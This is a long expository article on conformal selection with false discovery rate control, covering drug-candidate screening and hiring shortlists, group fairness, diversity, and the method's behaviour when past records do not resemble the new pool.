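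Good error control on very small datasets can be less useful than it sounds. One of the Merck datasets has 3,212 compounds, of which 5.7% met the requirement. A tenth of it gives 112 calibration compounds and a test pool of 48, about three of which meet the requirement. At *q* = 10%, the shortest non-empty list the method can return has five compounds, more than the number that qualify, so it can keep the false discovery rate within 10% only by usually selecting nothing.

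A drug candidate also has to meet more than one requirement. Bai and colleagues warn that running conformal selection separately for each requirement does not control the FDR among the compounds selected for all of them. Suppose there are two requirements, and the list for each has 100 compounds, ten of which fail it. If only 20 compounds are on both lists, they could be the ten failures from each list, in which case none of them would meet both requirements.

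The way the researchers split the data limits what these comparisons can show. Merck had divided each dataset by date, so that a model could be trained on older compounds and tested on newer ones. Bai and colleagues used only the older part and split it at random, and Jin and Candès also split their data at random. A random split guarantees that past and new candidates are exchangeable, which is the procedure's main assumption. The experiments therefore confirm that the procedure works when this assumption holds, and measure how many targets it finds. They don't test whether a laboratory's future compounds will resemble the ones it has already measured. Historical data may, for example, contain an unusually high share of successes, a problem that Choi examines with shifted pools from the solubility database AqSolDB.

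### Pass, fail or undecided

A single cutoff forces a decision on compounds that the model can hardly tell apart. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Go/No-Go Decisions*, give the example of a heart safety test with a limit of 10 micromolar. Two similar compounds with predicted values of 9.9 and 10.1 would receive opposite decisions, although the difference is well within the error of both the model and the assay. They propose two limits, with an undecided group between them. This is worthwhile only if the laboratory has a cheaper follow-up test for the undecided compounds.

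The method has two versions. One selects borderline compounds for follow-up, and all others keep a pass or fail label by default. The other starts with every compound undecided and gives a pass or fail label only when the evidence is strong enough. In both versions, a model estimates the chance that a compound belongs to the group being sought, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, applied to conformal p-values, sets the cutoff.

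The second version's guarantee limits the share of truly borderline compounds among those labelled pass or fail, but doesn't count failing compounds labelled as passes as errors. If 100 compounds receive a label, of which 10 are truly borderline and another 20 are failures labelled as passes, the false discovery proportion by this definition is 10%, although 30 labels are wrong. Ordinary conformal selection with the pass limit as the requirement would give more protection to a laboratory that mainly wants to avoid advancing bad compounds.

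Shi and colleagues tested the version for finding borderline compounds on the 15 Merck datasets, again with random splits. The error rate stayed reasonably close to the target. They also tested a simpler approach that ran a separate conformal selection at each limit and took the overlap, and its error rate exceeded the target on several datasets. Bai and colleagues had warned about this problem with combined requirements.

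They also tried to account for some mistakes costing more than others. In this experiment, sending a failing compound to follow-up cost ten times as much as delaying a good one. Lowering the scores of compounds that were likely to fail reduced the average cost on the two datasets they show in detail, but hardly changed the false discovery proportion. The mistakes were less costly rather than fewer, so a measure that only counts errors cannot detect the saving. A strong adjustment also reduced the power of the conformal version.

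### Tests on new compounds

Jin and Candès, Bai and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues worked with molecules that laboratories had already measured. None reports a prospective test, in which conformal selection chooses untested compounds and a laboratory then checks them.

*Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning guided docking screens* reports using conformal prediction to decide which of 3.5 billion compounds to dock. The team first docked a million compounds and trained a model to recognise the ones with the best docking scores. This approach reduced the computation needed more than a thousandfold, and laboratory tests of the final picks found molecules that bind to the intended proteins. But the conformal step predicted docking scores, not laboratory results, so it did not limit the share of picks that would fail in the laboratory.

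A convincing prospective test would need more than one shortlist of the length seen in the HIV data. Suppose a laboratory tests 26 compounds selected at a target FDR of 10%, but the true failure rate is 20%. It would see three or fewer failures about one time in five, and might conclude that the method had worked. Shortlists from several separate pools would provide a better test, because the FDR guarantee applies to the average over repetitions.

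## What is known about hiring, and who is wrongly left out

The evidence from hiring is much weaker than the evidence from drug screening, mainly because employers seldom release data about applicants, while laboratories publish test results for thousands of molecules. Jin and Candès note that company recruitment data are often confidential, and they used a small public dataset for their hiring test. In *Causal Synthetic Data Generation in Recruitment*, Iommi, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) respond to the same shortage by generating artificial data.

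### A test on 215 students

Each of the dataset's 215 records gives a person's education, work experience, gender and specialisation, and whether they got a job offer. Jin and Candès trained a gradient boosting model on 86 records, used another 86 for calibration, and treated the remaining 43 as new applicants. They repeated this 100 times with different random splits, at target FDRs of 10%, 20% and 50%.

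The average false discovery proportion stayed within the target at all three levels. With either the clipped score or outcome minus prediction, the method found almost all the qualified candidates at the 20% and 50% targets. Calibrating only on non-targets found far fewer, and its results varied more from run to run.

Jin and Candès describe the records as applicants for a position, but the data seem to come from a campus placement process. The records cover students at an unnamed campus, and the outcome is whether each one found a job through that process. OpenML's *Campus-Recruitment* (2022) and Baselight's *Campus Recruitment* both reproduce a description by Ben Roshan, an MBA student at Jain University in Bangalore, whose teachers supplied the data for a programming class. The salary column contains 45 different figures, which suggests many jobs rather than one vacancy.

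A target in this dataset is a student who received a job offer. The dataset has no information on how well anyone later did the job. Jin and Candès acknowledge treating the offer as a perfect proxy for being qualified, but offers also depend on employers' prejudices and the number of vacancies. The dataset also has no dates, so nobody can use it to check whether one year's students resemble the next year's.

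The 50% limit on false discoveries was also easy to meet in this pool. Salaries are missing for 67 of the 215 students, presumably those without an offer, so about 69% of the pool were targets. Interviewing everybody would give a false discovery proportion of about 31%.

At a target FDR of 0.5, conformal selection with the clipped score selects every student, however bad the model is. About 27 of the 86 calibration records would be non-targets, so no clipped p-value can be larger than (27 + 1) ÷ (86 + 1), or 0.32. All 43 p-values are below 0.5, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selects all 43 students, and even a model that gave random scores would find every qualified one. The procedure tests the model only if the target FDR is lower than the share of non-targets in the pool.

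The 20% target is a mild test of the model. A typical test pool has about 30 students with offers and 13 without. A shortlist with all 30 could include seven of the others and still have a false share below 20%. That list would have 37 names and save the employer only six interviews.

The high base rate also explains why calibration on non-targets did so poorly. This calibration makes every p-value about three times as large as the clipped version does, so when the user asks for 20%, it is as strict as the clipped version at about 6%.

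*Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) offers another indication of how predictable these outcomes are. It describes an experiment in which people played recruiters and received recommendations from a model that appears to have used the same 215 records. The model was right 83% of the time, while predicting an offer for everybody would have been right about 69% of the time.

The 100 runs reuse the same students, so they measure how much the results depend on the split, not how well the method would work at another school or in a company. The student data are also very different from a real job opening. The Fortune 500 firm that Li, Raymond and Bergman studied received about 200 applications per opening, interviewed about ten people and hired one. With 86 calibration records and a 20% target, the shortest non-empty list for 200 applicants would have 12 names, which is more than the firm interviewed.

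### A larger dataset of unclear origin

In *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2025) tested a version of conformal selection for applicants who arrive one at a time. They used 1,500 recruitment records from the dataset-sharing website Kaggle. They trained a gradient boosting model on 700, used 400 for calibration and treated the remaining 400 as arriving applicants. The target FDR was 20%.

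Over 100 runs, the false discovery proportion averaged close to 20%. By the 200th applicant, the method had found about 80% of the qualified people so far, compared with about 10% for a Bonferroni correction adapted to the same setting. Liu and colleagues adapted the correction themselves because there was no earlier method to compare against, and Bonferroni is a weak baseline when there are many candidates.

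It is unclear whether these 1,500 people exist. Liu and colleagues list the test among their real-world applications, but they describe the data only by its source and number of entries. The result could therefore come from computer-generated applicants, whose outcomes may follow a simpler pattern than those of real ones.

Even if the records are real, they may describe a later stage of hiring than shortlisting. In *A Novel Hybrid Machine Learning Model Based on Deep Learning for Predicting Recruitment Decisions*, Mehregan, Rezasoltani and Khani trained a model on what appear to be the same records. The strongest predictors were recruitment strategy, education level and interview score. An employer can't choose whom to interview with a model that needs an interview score. If Liu and colleagues also included that score, their test measures how well the method chooses among people an employer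 has already interviewed.

Some researchers ask recruiters to judge candidates and use those judgments as outcomes. In *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025), two recruiters independently reviewed 64 résumés from software engineers, and the more experienced recruiter's choices served as the reference. As the paper notes, these labels inherit any biases the recruiters have. With such labels, an FDR of 10% would mean that, on average, this recruiter would have turned down a tenth of the shortlist. The employer still would not know how many of the rest could do the job.

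### What employers have measured

Field studies come closer to real hiring, but none of those described earlier used FDR control, and their hit rates were lower than those in the experiments above. If the requirement is being hired or passing the final interview, the false discovery proportion was about 90% at the Fortune 500 firm. On the platform that Aka, Palikot and colleagues studied, it was 71% without reports from AI-led interviews and 54% with them. Meeting even a 50% FDR target would be an improvement, and a 10% target looks unrealistic with the information these employers had.

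FDR control alone would not have raised these hit rates if the employer had a fixed number of slots to fill. Adding p-values does not change which ten candidates rank highest, and the procedure can only indicate that the employer should choose fewer than ten. The drop from 71% to 54% came with additional information about the candidates.

An employer who wanted to use the procedure would also have trouble calibrating it, because firms know interview results only for the people they interviewed.

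### Limiting wrongful rejections

FDR control limits wasted interviews but not the rejection of qualified applicants. To protect those applicants, an employer can use the reversed procedure that Jin and Candès suggest, in which "selecting" an applicant means turning that person away. The employer flips the sign of the outcomes, so the null hypothesis becomes that the applicant is qualified, and the employer needs evidence to reject it. With the clipped score, the p-value is

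*p*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>reversed</sup> = (1 + number of past qualified applicants scoring no higher than *j*) ÷ (*n* + 1).

A small p-value means that very few qualified people on record scored as low as the candidate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then determines how many of the lowest scorers the employer may turn away.

Consider again an employer with 99 past applicants, 20 of them qualified, and a new group of 50. The employer wants at most 5% of the people it turns away to be qualified, on average. The limit for the *k*-th smallest p-value is 0.05 × *k* ÷ 50, or 0.001 × *k*. Suppose that the scores give these p-values:

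| Past qualified applicants scoring no higher | Reversed p-value | New applicants | Running total (*k*) | Limit at that *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 22 | 22 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 8 | 30 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 4 | 34 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 3 | 37 | 0.037 |
| 4 or more | 0.05 to 0.21 | 13 | 50 | 0.050 |

The largest *k* within its limit is 34, so the employer turns away 34 people and interviews the other 16. The procedure estimates that 50 × 0.03 = 1.5 of the 34 are qualified, or 4.4%.

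The guarantee requires more interviews. About a fifth of past applicants were qualified, so the new group should contain about ten qualified people. If the employer turns away 1.5 of them, the other 8.5 are among the 16 interviewees. Nearly half of the interviews then go to unqualified people, and an employer who cannot hold 16 interviews has to give up the guarantee.

The 5% limit also doesn't cap the share of qualified applicants who are wrongly left out, which in this example is 1.5 out of ten, or 15%.

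A target that is too loose offers no protection. No reversed p-value can exceed 21 ÷ 100 = 0.21, because only 20 past applicants were qualified. With a target of 25%, every p-value is therefore within the final limit, and the employer may turn away all 50 people. The guarantee still holds, since only about 20% of them are qualified. The target has to be well below the base rate. In a pool where 3% of applicants are qualified, even a 5% target would let the employer reject everyone.

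An employer can instead limit the chance that any given qualified applicant is rejected. This requires comparing newcomers only with the 20 qualified people on record:

*p*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>qualified</sup> = (1 + number of past qualified applicants scoring no higher than *j*) ÷ 21.

If past and new applicants are exchangeable, a qualified newcomer is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in a ranking with the 20 past qualified applicants, so the chance of coming last is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. An employer who turns away only people scoring below all 20 has at most a 4.8% chance of rejecting any given qualified applicant. A fixed cutoff is enough because this guarantee covers each qualified person rather than the make-up of the shortlist. In the example, the employer turns away 22 people and interviews 28, about two-thirds of whom are unqualified.

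An employer could run both the original and the reversed procedure, invite the strongest applicants, turn away the weakest and have someone read the applications in between. Rava, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved*, call such an undecided result an *indecision*. They point out that keeping both kinds of error low may be impossible if every case needs an immediate decision. With a poor model, most applicants end up in the middle group, so someone has to read most of the applications.

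### How one error rate can hide two

A limit on the average error says nothing about how the errors are spread. Suppose that an employer shortlists 100 people from two groups:

| | Shortlisted | Unqualified among them | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Group B | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Both groups | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The list meets a 10% target overall, although the false share is six times as high in group B.

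This can happen even if the model is unbiased. Suppose that it gives each person's true chance of being qualified, and that the employer shortlists everyone with a chance of at least 70%. All 80 people from group A have a chance of 95%, and all 20 from group B have a chance of 70%. The expected number of unqualified people is four in group A and six in group B, as in the table. The share is higher in group B because its candidates are closer to the same cutoff.

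Rava and colleagues found such a gap in data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a model to predict who would commit another crime, and set the cutoff so that at most 25% of the people labelled as reoffenders would be mislabelled. The overall error rate among those people was close to 25%, but the rates for individual racial groups were far from it.

Rava and colleagues also simulated mortgage applicants and set a 10% target for the share of wrong labels among people the model marked as likely to default. Half of the men defaulted, while the rate for women varied between simulations from 15% to 85%. The overall error rate stayed at the target, but the error rates for men and women moved apart as their default rates did. Perfect probability estimates would not have closed the gap. Leaving gender out of the model widened it, and Rava and colleagues warn that other features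 can stand in for gender.

When a court wrongly treats a defendant as a likely reoffender, the false selection harms the defendant, so a group with a higher rate of false selections bears more of the harm. In hiring, a false selection mostly harms the employer. Group B's 30% rate might still harm its members, for example if interviewers come to expect less of them. But the more serious harm in hiring falls on qualified people who are left off the list, and the table above doesn't include them.

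### A separate limit for each group

Rava and colleagues propose a method that controls the error rate within each group. It gives each new candidate an *R-value*, which estimates the false share in that candidate's group if the list stopped there. For a candidate *j* in group *a*,

*R*<sub>*j*</sub> = [(1 + past non-targets in group *a* scoring at least as high) ÷ (*n*<sub>*a*</sub> + 1)] ÷ [(new candidates in group *a* scoring at least as high) ÷ *m*<sub>*a*</sub>],

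where *n*<sub>*a*</sub> and *m*<sub>*a*</sub> are the numbers of calibration cases and new candidates in the group. Values above 1 count as 1, and an adjustment ensures that a higher score within a group never gets a worse R-value. The user selects everyone whose R-value is at or below the target.

Suppose a group has 49 past applicants and 20 new ones. Two unqualified past applicants scored at least as high as one new applicant, and so did eight of the new applicants, including that applicant. The applicant's R-value is (3 ÷ 50) ÷ (8 ÷ 20) = 0.15. This is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure's estimate of the false share with clipped p-values, calculated within one group.

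Rava and colleagues prove that each group's error rate is at most the target times a factor that is usually very close to 1. The factor compares the share of non-targets among the group's new members with the share in its calibration data. The proof requires exchangeability but no assumption about the model's accuracy. They recommend training the model with group as a feature, because this gives better scores, and adjusting for fairness afterwards.

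Limiting the FDR within each group doesn't guarantee the same limit for the combined list. Suppose that neither group has any qualified people, and that each group's list is non-empty in 10% of repetitions, independently of the other. Each group then has an FDR of 10%. But at least one list is non-empty in 19% of repetitions, and everyone listed is unqualified, so the combined list has an FDR of 19%. The difference shrinks when both groups reliably have long lists.

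Separate calibration restricts small groups most. If 19 of an employer's 99 past applicants belong to group B, the shortest non-empty list at a 20% false discovery rate target covers 1 ÷ (0.2 × 20), or a quarter, of the group's new applicants, compared with 5% when the two groups are calibrated together. If group B has 12 new applicants, an outstanding one can be shortlisted only if at least two others are too.

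A stricter limit can also remove the people it was supposed to treat fairly. In the example with true probabilities, each of the 20 shortlisted people from group B has a 30% chance of being unqualified, so no choice among them brings the expected share of unqualified people down to 10%. An employer who insists on 10% in each group must usually drop all 20, about 14 of whom are qualified. Group A is well below its limit, so the employer could add more of its members instead.

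Protecting qualified members of each group would require running the reversed procedure separately for each group, which needs even more data. Suppose that only four of group B's 19 past applicants were qualified. A newcomer who scored below all four would have a qualified-only p-value of 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. To keep the chance of rejecting a qualified member of group B at or below 5%, the employer could not use the score to reject anyone in the group. It would need records of at least 19 qualified past applicants from group B before it could.

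Using group membership in the decision is also controversial, because two people with the same score can get different results if they belong to different groups. Rava and colleagues prefer R-values to openly setting a different cutoff for each group, which they note could raise concerns about discrimination. With R-values, everyone faces the same cutoff. But R-values are still calculated separately for each group, and an employer can't calculate them without knowing each applicant's group.

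### Selection rates are a different measure

Tests for discrimination in hiring often compare *selection rates*, the share of each group's applicants whom the employer selects. *A Multi-Stage Framework for Bias Detection and Mitigation in AI-Driven Recruitment Systems* (Assafuah, Turner and colleagues, 2026) uses the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. Under this rule of thumb, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest rate among the groups.

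The 80% rule compares groups' selection rates without regard to whether the people selected are qualified. Suppose the shortlist of 100 includes 80 of 400 applicants from group A and 20 of 100 from group B. Both selection rates are 20%, so the list passes, although 5% of those selected from group A and 30% of those selected from group B are unqualified. If group B had 200 applicants, its selection rate would be 10%, half of group A's, and the same list would fail. An employer who dropped all 20 members of group B to meet a 10% error limit would reduce that group's selection rate to zero.

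Applicants may care more about a third measure, the share of each group's qualified people who reach the shortlist. Suppose group A has 95 qualified applicants and group B has 40. The shortlist includes 76 (80%) of those in group A but only 14 (35%) of those in group B. Assafuah and colleagues report the difference between these shares, called the *equal opportunity difference*, alongside selection rates. They also note that improving one fairness measure can worsen another.

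In one experiment, the lowest ratio of selection rates before any correction was 0.19. The researchers then rebalanced the training data, added fairness constraints to the training and searched for a separate cutoff for each group. All three models then reached a ratio of at least 0.80, and accuracy fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. The equal opportunity difference shrank by 47% to 75%. The results are encouraging, but the data come from the 1994 US census, so the people in them had not applied for the jobs in question and no employer had assessed them.

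### Making the shortlist more diverse

Some employers want a shortlist that is varied as well as accurate. They might run conformal selection and then remove people from the larger group, but this can break the FDR guarantee. Suppose an employer balances the list of 100 by keeping all 20 people from group B and a random 20 of the 80 from group A. On average, the new list will include six unqualified people from group B and one from group A. That is seven out of 40, or 17.5%, compared with 10% in the original list.

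*Diversifying conformal selections* (Nair, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that removes candidates while keeping the FDR within the chosen limit. It replaces p-values with *e-values*, and a large e-value is evidence that a candidate is a target. A candidate's e-value must average at most 1 over repetitions, counting it as zero in any repetition where the candidate is a target.

A user may then choose any list in which every candidate's e-value is at least *m* ÷ (*q* × length of the list). With 50 applicants and a 20% target, everyone on a list of ten needs an e-value of at least 25, while everyone on a list of five needs at least 50. The shorter list requires stronger evidence because each error makes up a larger share of it.

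This condition is enough to control the FDR. As in the proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, each candidate may contribute at most *q*/*m* on average. A non-target on a list of *k* people contributes 1/*k*. The condition keeps this no larger than *q*/*m* times that person's e-value, which averages at most 1 when counted in this way. The proof holds however the user chooses among lists that meet the condition, so the user can choose the most diverse one.

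The e-values depend on where a scan through the ranked candidates stops. Nair and colleagues show that any stopping rule that doesn't look ahead gives valid e-values, and they search for the rule that gives the greatest expected diversity.

The user must also choose a measure of diversity. For groups such as gender, Nair and colleagues suggest the *underrepresentation index*, the share of the list that belongs to its smallest group. A list with 80 people from one group and 20 from another has an index of 0.2, and an even split has the maximum of 0.5. But a list of two people, one from each group, also reaches 0.5, so a user who relies only on this index may get a very short list.

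Other measures also reward longer lists. The Sharpe ratio, which comes from finance, divides the number of candidates by the square root of the sum of all their pairwise similarities, including each candidate's similarity to itself. If identical candidates have a similarity of 1 and unrelated ones have a similarity of 0, four identical candidates score 4 ÷ √16 = 1 and four unrelated ones score 4 ÷ √4 = 2. This suits a laboratory that wants to avoid making several molecules of the same kind.

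Nair and colleagues tried the method on the same student placement records that Jin and Candès used. It produced more diverse lists than ordinary conformal selection at the same target FDR, and diversity increased as the target became looser. The dataset's small size and high share of successful students limit this result too.

At a given FDR target, the method only removes people from the list that conformal selection would have produced, and some of those removed may be promising candidates from the larger group. An employer who wants to add people from the smaller group has to accept a higher FDR. Nair and colleagues envisage a model that predicts performance without using attributes such as race or gender. The method would use these attributes only to choose among candidates, but a person could still lose an interview because of them.

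Computing the shortlist is fast and exact with the underrepresentation index, but it can be slow with most other measures, which require solving many difficult optimisation problems. Nair and colleagues offer shortcuts that could raise the FDR by a known factor, although they saw no increase in their experiments. The FDR limit also applies only to the list as a whole. A shortlist with 20 people from each of two groups could meet a 10% target even if four people from one group, a fifth of its places, were unqualified and everyone from the other was qualified.

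## When past records do not resemble the new pool

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, and most of the experiments ensured it by splitting a single dataset at random. An employer or laboratory has to calibrate on the records it has, then select from a pool that may differ from them. The new pool may contain fewer targets, a different mix of candidates, or non-targets that the model overrates more. The records may also cover only previously selected candidates, or contain wrong outcomes.

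### Fewer targets than before

A laboratory's archive may hold an unusually high share of successful compounds, while most compounds in the new pool will fail. Let *p* be the share of non-targets in the records and *r* their share in the new pool. Choi works out how high the FDR can go if this share is all that changes for non-targets, so that their scores follow the same distribution in both. With clipped p-values and large samples, the worst case is

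FDR = *r* × min(1, *q*/*p*).

If the target FDR is 10% and non-targets make up 20% of the records but 80% of the new pool, the actual FDR is 0.8 × (0.1 / 0.2) = 40%, four times the target.

A crude model that gives only high or low scores can come very close to this limit. Suppose it gives a high score to 10% of non-targets and to just over 60% of targets. In a pool of 1,000, about 200 candidates score high, and 80 of them are non-targets. In the records, only a fifth of the cases are non-targets and a tenth of those scored high, so high-scoring non-targets make up 2% of the records. Every high scorer in the new pool therefore gets a p-value of about 0.02. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) estimate is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 non-targets among the 200, or 10%, so the procedure selects all 200 candidates, even though 40% of them are non-targets.

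If non-targets are at least as common in the records as in the new pool, the FDR stays within the target. If non-targets make up a smaller share of the records than *q*, a user with enough calibration data will almost always select the entire pool.

The usual remedy is to calibrate on non-targets only, since those p-values don't use the base rate in the records. The FDR is then at most *q* × *r*, as long as non-targets still score as they used to. Choi compared the two methods in simulations with 999 past cases, 2,000 new candidates and a 10% target:

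| Non-targets in records | Non-targets in new pool | Clipped: FDR | Clipped: power | Non-targets only: FDR | Non-targets only: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 30.4% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 62.8% |
| 20% | 95% | 31.9% | 79.4% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 80% | 6.4% | 76.1% | 4.4% | 71.2% |
| 80% | 50% | 3.8% | 86.7% | 2.7% | 84.3% |

In the second row, calibrating only on non-targets finds almost nothing. The records contain only about 200 non-targets, so the shortest possible list has about 100 names, roughly the number of targets in the pool.

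If targets are even rarer, this minimum length limits power no matter how good the model is. With 199 past non-targets and only 20 targets in a pool of 2,000, power can't exceed 12.4%. Choi calculates that if 1% of a very large pool are targets, the laboratory needs at least 900 past non-targets before its power can approach 100%.

A correction by the statistician John Storey can recover some of the lost power by estimating the share of non-targets from the new pool. Non-targets' p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so about half should be above 0.5. If 420 of 1,000 candidates have p-values above 0.5, the pool contains roughly 840 non-targets, and the user can run the BH procedure at 11.9% (10% ÷ 0.84) instead of 10%. In one of Choi's simulations with a trained model, the correction raised power from 51% to 59%, with an FDR of 8.8%. The clipped version had an FDR of 39.9% on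 the same data.

### Non-targets that score higher than before

Calibrating only on non-targets fails if the new pool contains a kind of non-target that the model scores too highly and that is missing from the records. Even a small number of these can cause the failure.

Choi gives a worst-case example with 999 past non-targets and 2,000 new candidates, 80% of them non-targets. Suppose that 1.5% of the new non-targets score higher than any past non-target, and that the model gives every real target a low score. These high-scoring non-targets all get the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, and 20 of them are enough to form a list at a 10% FDR level. The pool contains 24 of them on average and has an 82% chance of containing at least 20. The resulting list contains only errors, so the FDR is at least 82%.

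The FDR is even higher in a larger pool. These candidates make up 1.2% of the pool on average, and 1% is enough for a list. As the pool grows, their share varies less by chance, and the FDR approaches 100%. The docking artifacts that Lyu and colleagues studied could have this effect if a laboratory calibrated on a small library with few artifacts and then screened a huge one.

More calibration data makes the worst case easier to reach, because it allows shorter lists. With 999 past non-targets, the overrated group has to exceed 1.25% of the new non-targets to drive the FDR towards 100%. With 9,999, it only has to exceed 0.125%.

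Choi also proves an upper limit. Let *ε* be the largest difference between the probabilities that a past and a new non-target score in any given range or set of ranges. With *k* past non-targets, the FDR is at most

*q* × *r* × (1 + (*k* + 1) × *ε*).

If *k* is 999 and *ε* is 0.0001, the limit rises by only a tenth. But a user would have to know that the mismatch is this small, and a few hundred labelled candidates can't show that.

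### A random sample from the new pool

A laboratory can avoid relying on its old records by first testing a random sample of the new pool, which Choi calls a *pilot*. The pilot replaces the old calibration data in the formula for the clipped p-value, and the laboratory selects from the remaining candidates. The ordinary guarantee then holds no matter how unrepresentative the old records are, because the pilot and the remaining candidates come from the same population. The proof requires the sample to be random, so it doesn't cover a laboratory that picks pilot compounds by their features or keeps testing until it has found enough hits.

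The old records can still train the model, since a poor model affects power rather than validity. In *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data*, Liu, Zhu and Wang (2026) train a model on outside patient data to find patients who would benefit from a treatment, but calibrate only on data from a randomised trial.

Adding the old non-targets to a small pilot gives finer p-values and often more power if the old and new non-targets have similar scores. If they don't, the limit on the FDR can grow by a factor of (*K* + *B* + 1) ÷ (*B* + 1), where *K* is the number of old non-targets and *B* the number in the pilot. With 199 old non-targets and 80 in the pilot, the factor is about 3.5. The user could divide the target FDR by 3.5 to compensate, but Choi proves that using the combined records would then select only candidates that the pilot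 alone would have selected.

Choi tested these options on AqSolDB, a database of measured solubility in water, with highly soluble molecules as the targets. Choi trained a random forest on 2,994 of the 9,980 molecules and used the rest to build records and new pools. In each of the 1,000 repetitions, about 20% of the 999 records and about 80% of the 2,000 molecules in the pool were non-targets. Choi set the FDR limit at 10%.

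In one version Choi drew the past non-targets at random. In the other two, Choi favoured non-targets with a high or low log P, a measure of how much a molecule prefers oily surroundings to water. Each cell gives the FDR followed by the power:

| Calibration data | Random past non-targets | Mostly high log P | Mostly low log P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records (clipped) | 39.0% / 71.9% | 61.9% / 93.6% | 10.5% / 22.3% |
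| Past non-targets only | 4.0% / 8.0% | 20.6% / 40.5% | 0.03% / 0.06% |
| Pilot of 100 plus past non-targets | 7.8% / 15.6% | 17.7% / 35.2% | 1.9% / 3.8% |
| Pilot of 500 plus past non-targets | 8.5% / 16.1% | 11.6% / 22.6% | 4.0% / 7.8% |
| Pilot of 100 alone | 3.4% / 6.9% | 3.4% / 7.1% | 3.9% / 8.6% |
| Pilot of 500 alone | 7.7% / 14.7% | 7.3% / 13.9% | 7.7% / 16.1% |

The high log P column is the most dangerous. Molecules with high log P prefer oil to water and are usually poorly soluble, so the model probably gave these past non-targets low scores. That made new non-targets look good by comparison. Only the two pilots used alone kept the FDR below 10% in all three columns.

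A pilot requires a lot of testing relative to the number of targets on the resulting shortlist. A fifth of the pool is soluble, so a random pilot of 500 molecules contains about 100 targets. The resulting shortlist contains only about 59 of the 400 targets among the other 2,000 molecules. A laboratory would therefore find more targets in the pilot than on the shortlist, although it would have to test 500 molecules to find them. A pilot of 100 contains about 20 targets, and its shortlist contains about 28. A pilot makes more sense if the laboratory will use the same model on a much larger pool.

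Choi created these mismatches artificially, but similar ones arise when chemists move to unfamiliar molecules. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, tested this on 4,200 molecules with measured lipophilicity (how well they dissolve in fat). They grouped the molecules by scaffold, the core framework of rings and links, and trained a model on the more common scaffolds. It then had to find highly lipophilic molecules among 832 whose scaffolds each occurred only once in the data. Over 18 repetitions, they compared calibration on 441 molecules with familiar scaffolds and on 428 with new ones:

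| Target FDR | Familiar scaffolds: FDR | New scaffolds: FDR | New scaffolds: empty lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29.8% | 13.9% | 67% |
| 20% | 30.3% | 16.5% | 33% |
| 30% | 35.8% | 30.2% | 17% |

Srivastava and Kassetty explain that the model was more accurate on familiar scaffolds, so too few of the non-targets used for calibration had high scores. This made the p-values of new molecules too small. The random split of the new-scaffold molecules guarantees an FDR within the target, and the 13.9% is compatible with that because its 95% interval runs from 0% to 31%.

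At a 20% target, calibrating on new scaffolds produced lists of about 16 molecules on average, and half the lists had five or fewer. The laboratory would first have had to measure 428 new-scaffold molecules. The hit rate was almost the same as for an equally long list of the top scorers, so the laboratory would have used those measurements mainly to decide how many molecules to select.

### A different mix of candidates

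The new pool sometimes differs from the records only in its mix of features. An employer that used to attract mostly experienced applicants might now attract many recent graduates. If applicants with the same features are as likely to be qualified as before, statisticians call this *covariate shift*. The employer can correct for it by giving past applicants different weights.

In *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès define the weight *w*(*x*) as the frequency of features *x* in the new pool divided by their frequency in the records. With the clipped score and no ties, the weighted p-value is

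*p*<sub>*j*</sub> = (*w*<sub>*j*</sub> + total weight of past non-targets scoring higher than *j*) ÷ (*w*<sub>*j*</sub> + total weight of all past candidates),

where *w*<sub>*j*</sub> is the new candidate's own weight. If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary p-value.

Suppose that 90 of an employer's 99 past applicants were experienced and nine were recent graduates, while the new pool is split evenly between the two groups. Each past graduate gets a weight of 50% ÷ 9.1% = 5.5, and each experienced past applicant gets 0.55. Two unqualified past applicants, one from each group, scored higher than one of the graduates in the new pool. That graduate's ordinary p-value would be 3 ÷ 100 = 0.03, but the weighted one is (5.5 + 0.55 + 5.5) ÷ (5.5 + 99) = 0.11. An experienced applicant in the new pool with the same score would get a weighted p-value of 0.066.

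The weighted p-values are larger here because the employer has only nine past graduates to represent half the new pool. Even a graduate who outscored everyone on record would get a weighted p-value of 0.053.

Each weighted p-value is valid on its own, but the proof that BH controls the FDR no longer works. That proof relies on the shared past cases moving all the p-values in the same direction. With unequal weights, an unqualified newcomer's p-value may be small only because the past applicants who scored higher happen to have small weights. Jin and Candès show that the other p-values can then be larger, so a false selection may tend to appear on a short list, where it makes up a larger share of the selections.

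*Almost Controlled* (2026) proves, with two examples checked in exact arithmetic, that the FDR can exceed the target when BH is used with weighted p-values. But one of the examples needs extreme weights, which differ by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7 times the number of calibration cases. In all of Jin and Candès's experiments, the procedure kept the FDR within the target. They also prove that it does so in large samples if the weights are bounded.

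For a guarantee in samples of any size, Jin and Candès developed *weighted conformalized selection*. It works as follows:

1. For each new candidate *j*, recompute the other candidates' p-values as if *j* belonged to the calibration data.
2. Set *j*'s own p-value to zero, run BH, and record the length of the resulting list, *L*<sub>*j*</sub>.
3. Keep *j* for now if its real p-value is at most *q* × *L*<sub>*j*</sub> ÷ *m*, where *m* is the size of the pool.
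4. Find the largest number *t* for which at least *t* of the remaining candidates have *L*<sub>*j*</sub> ≤ *t*, and select those candidates.

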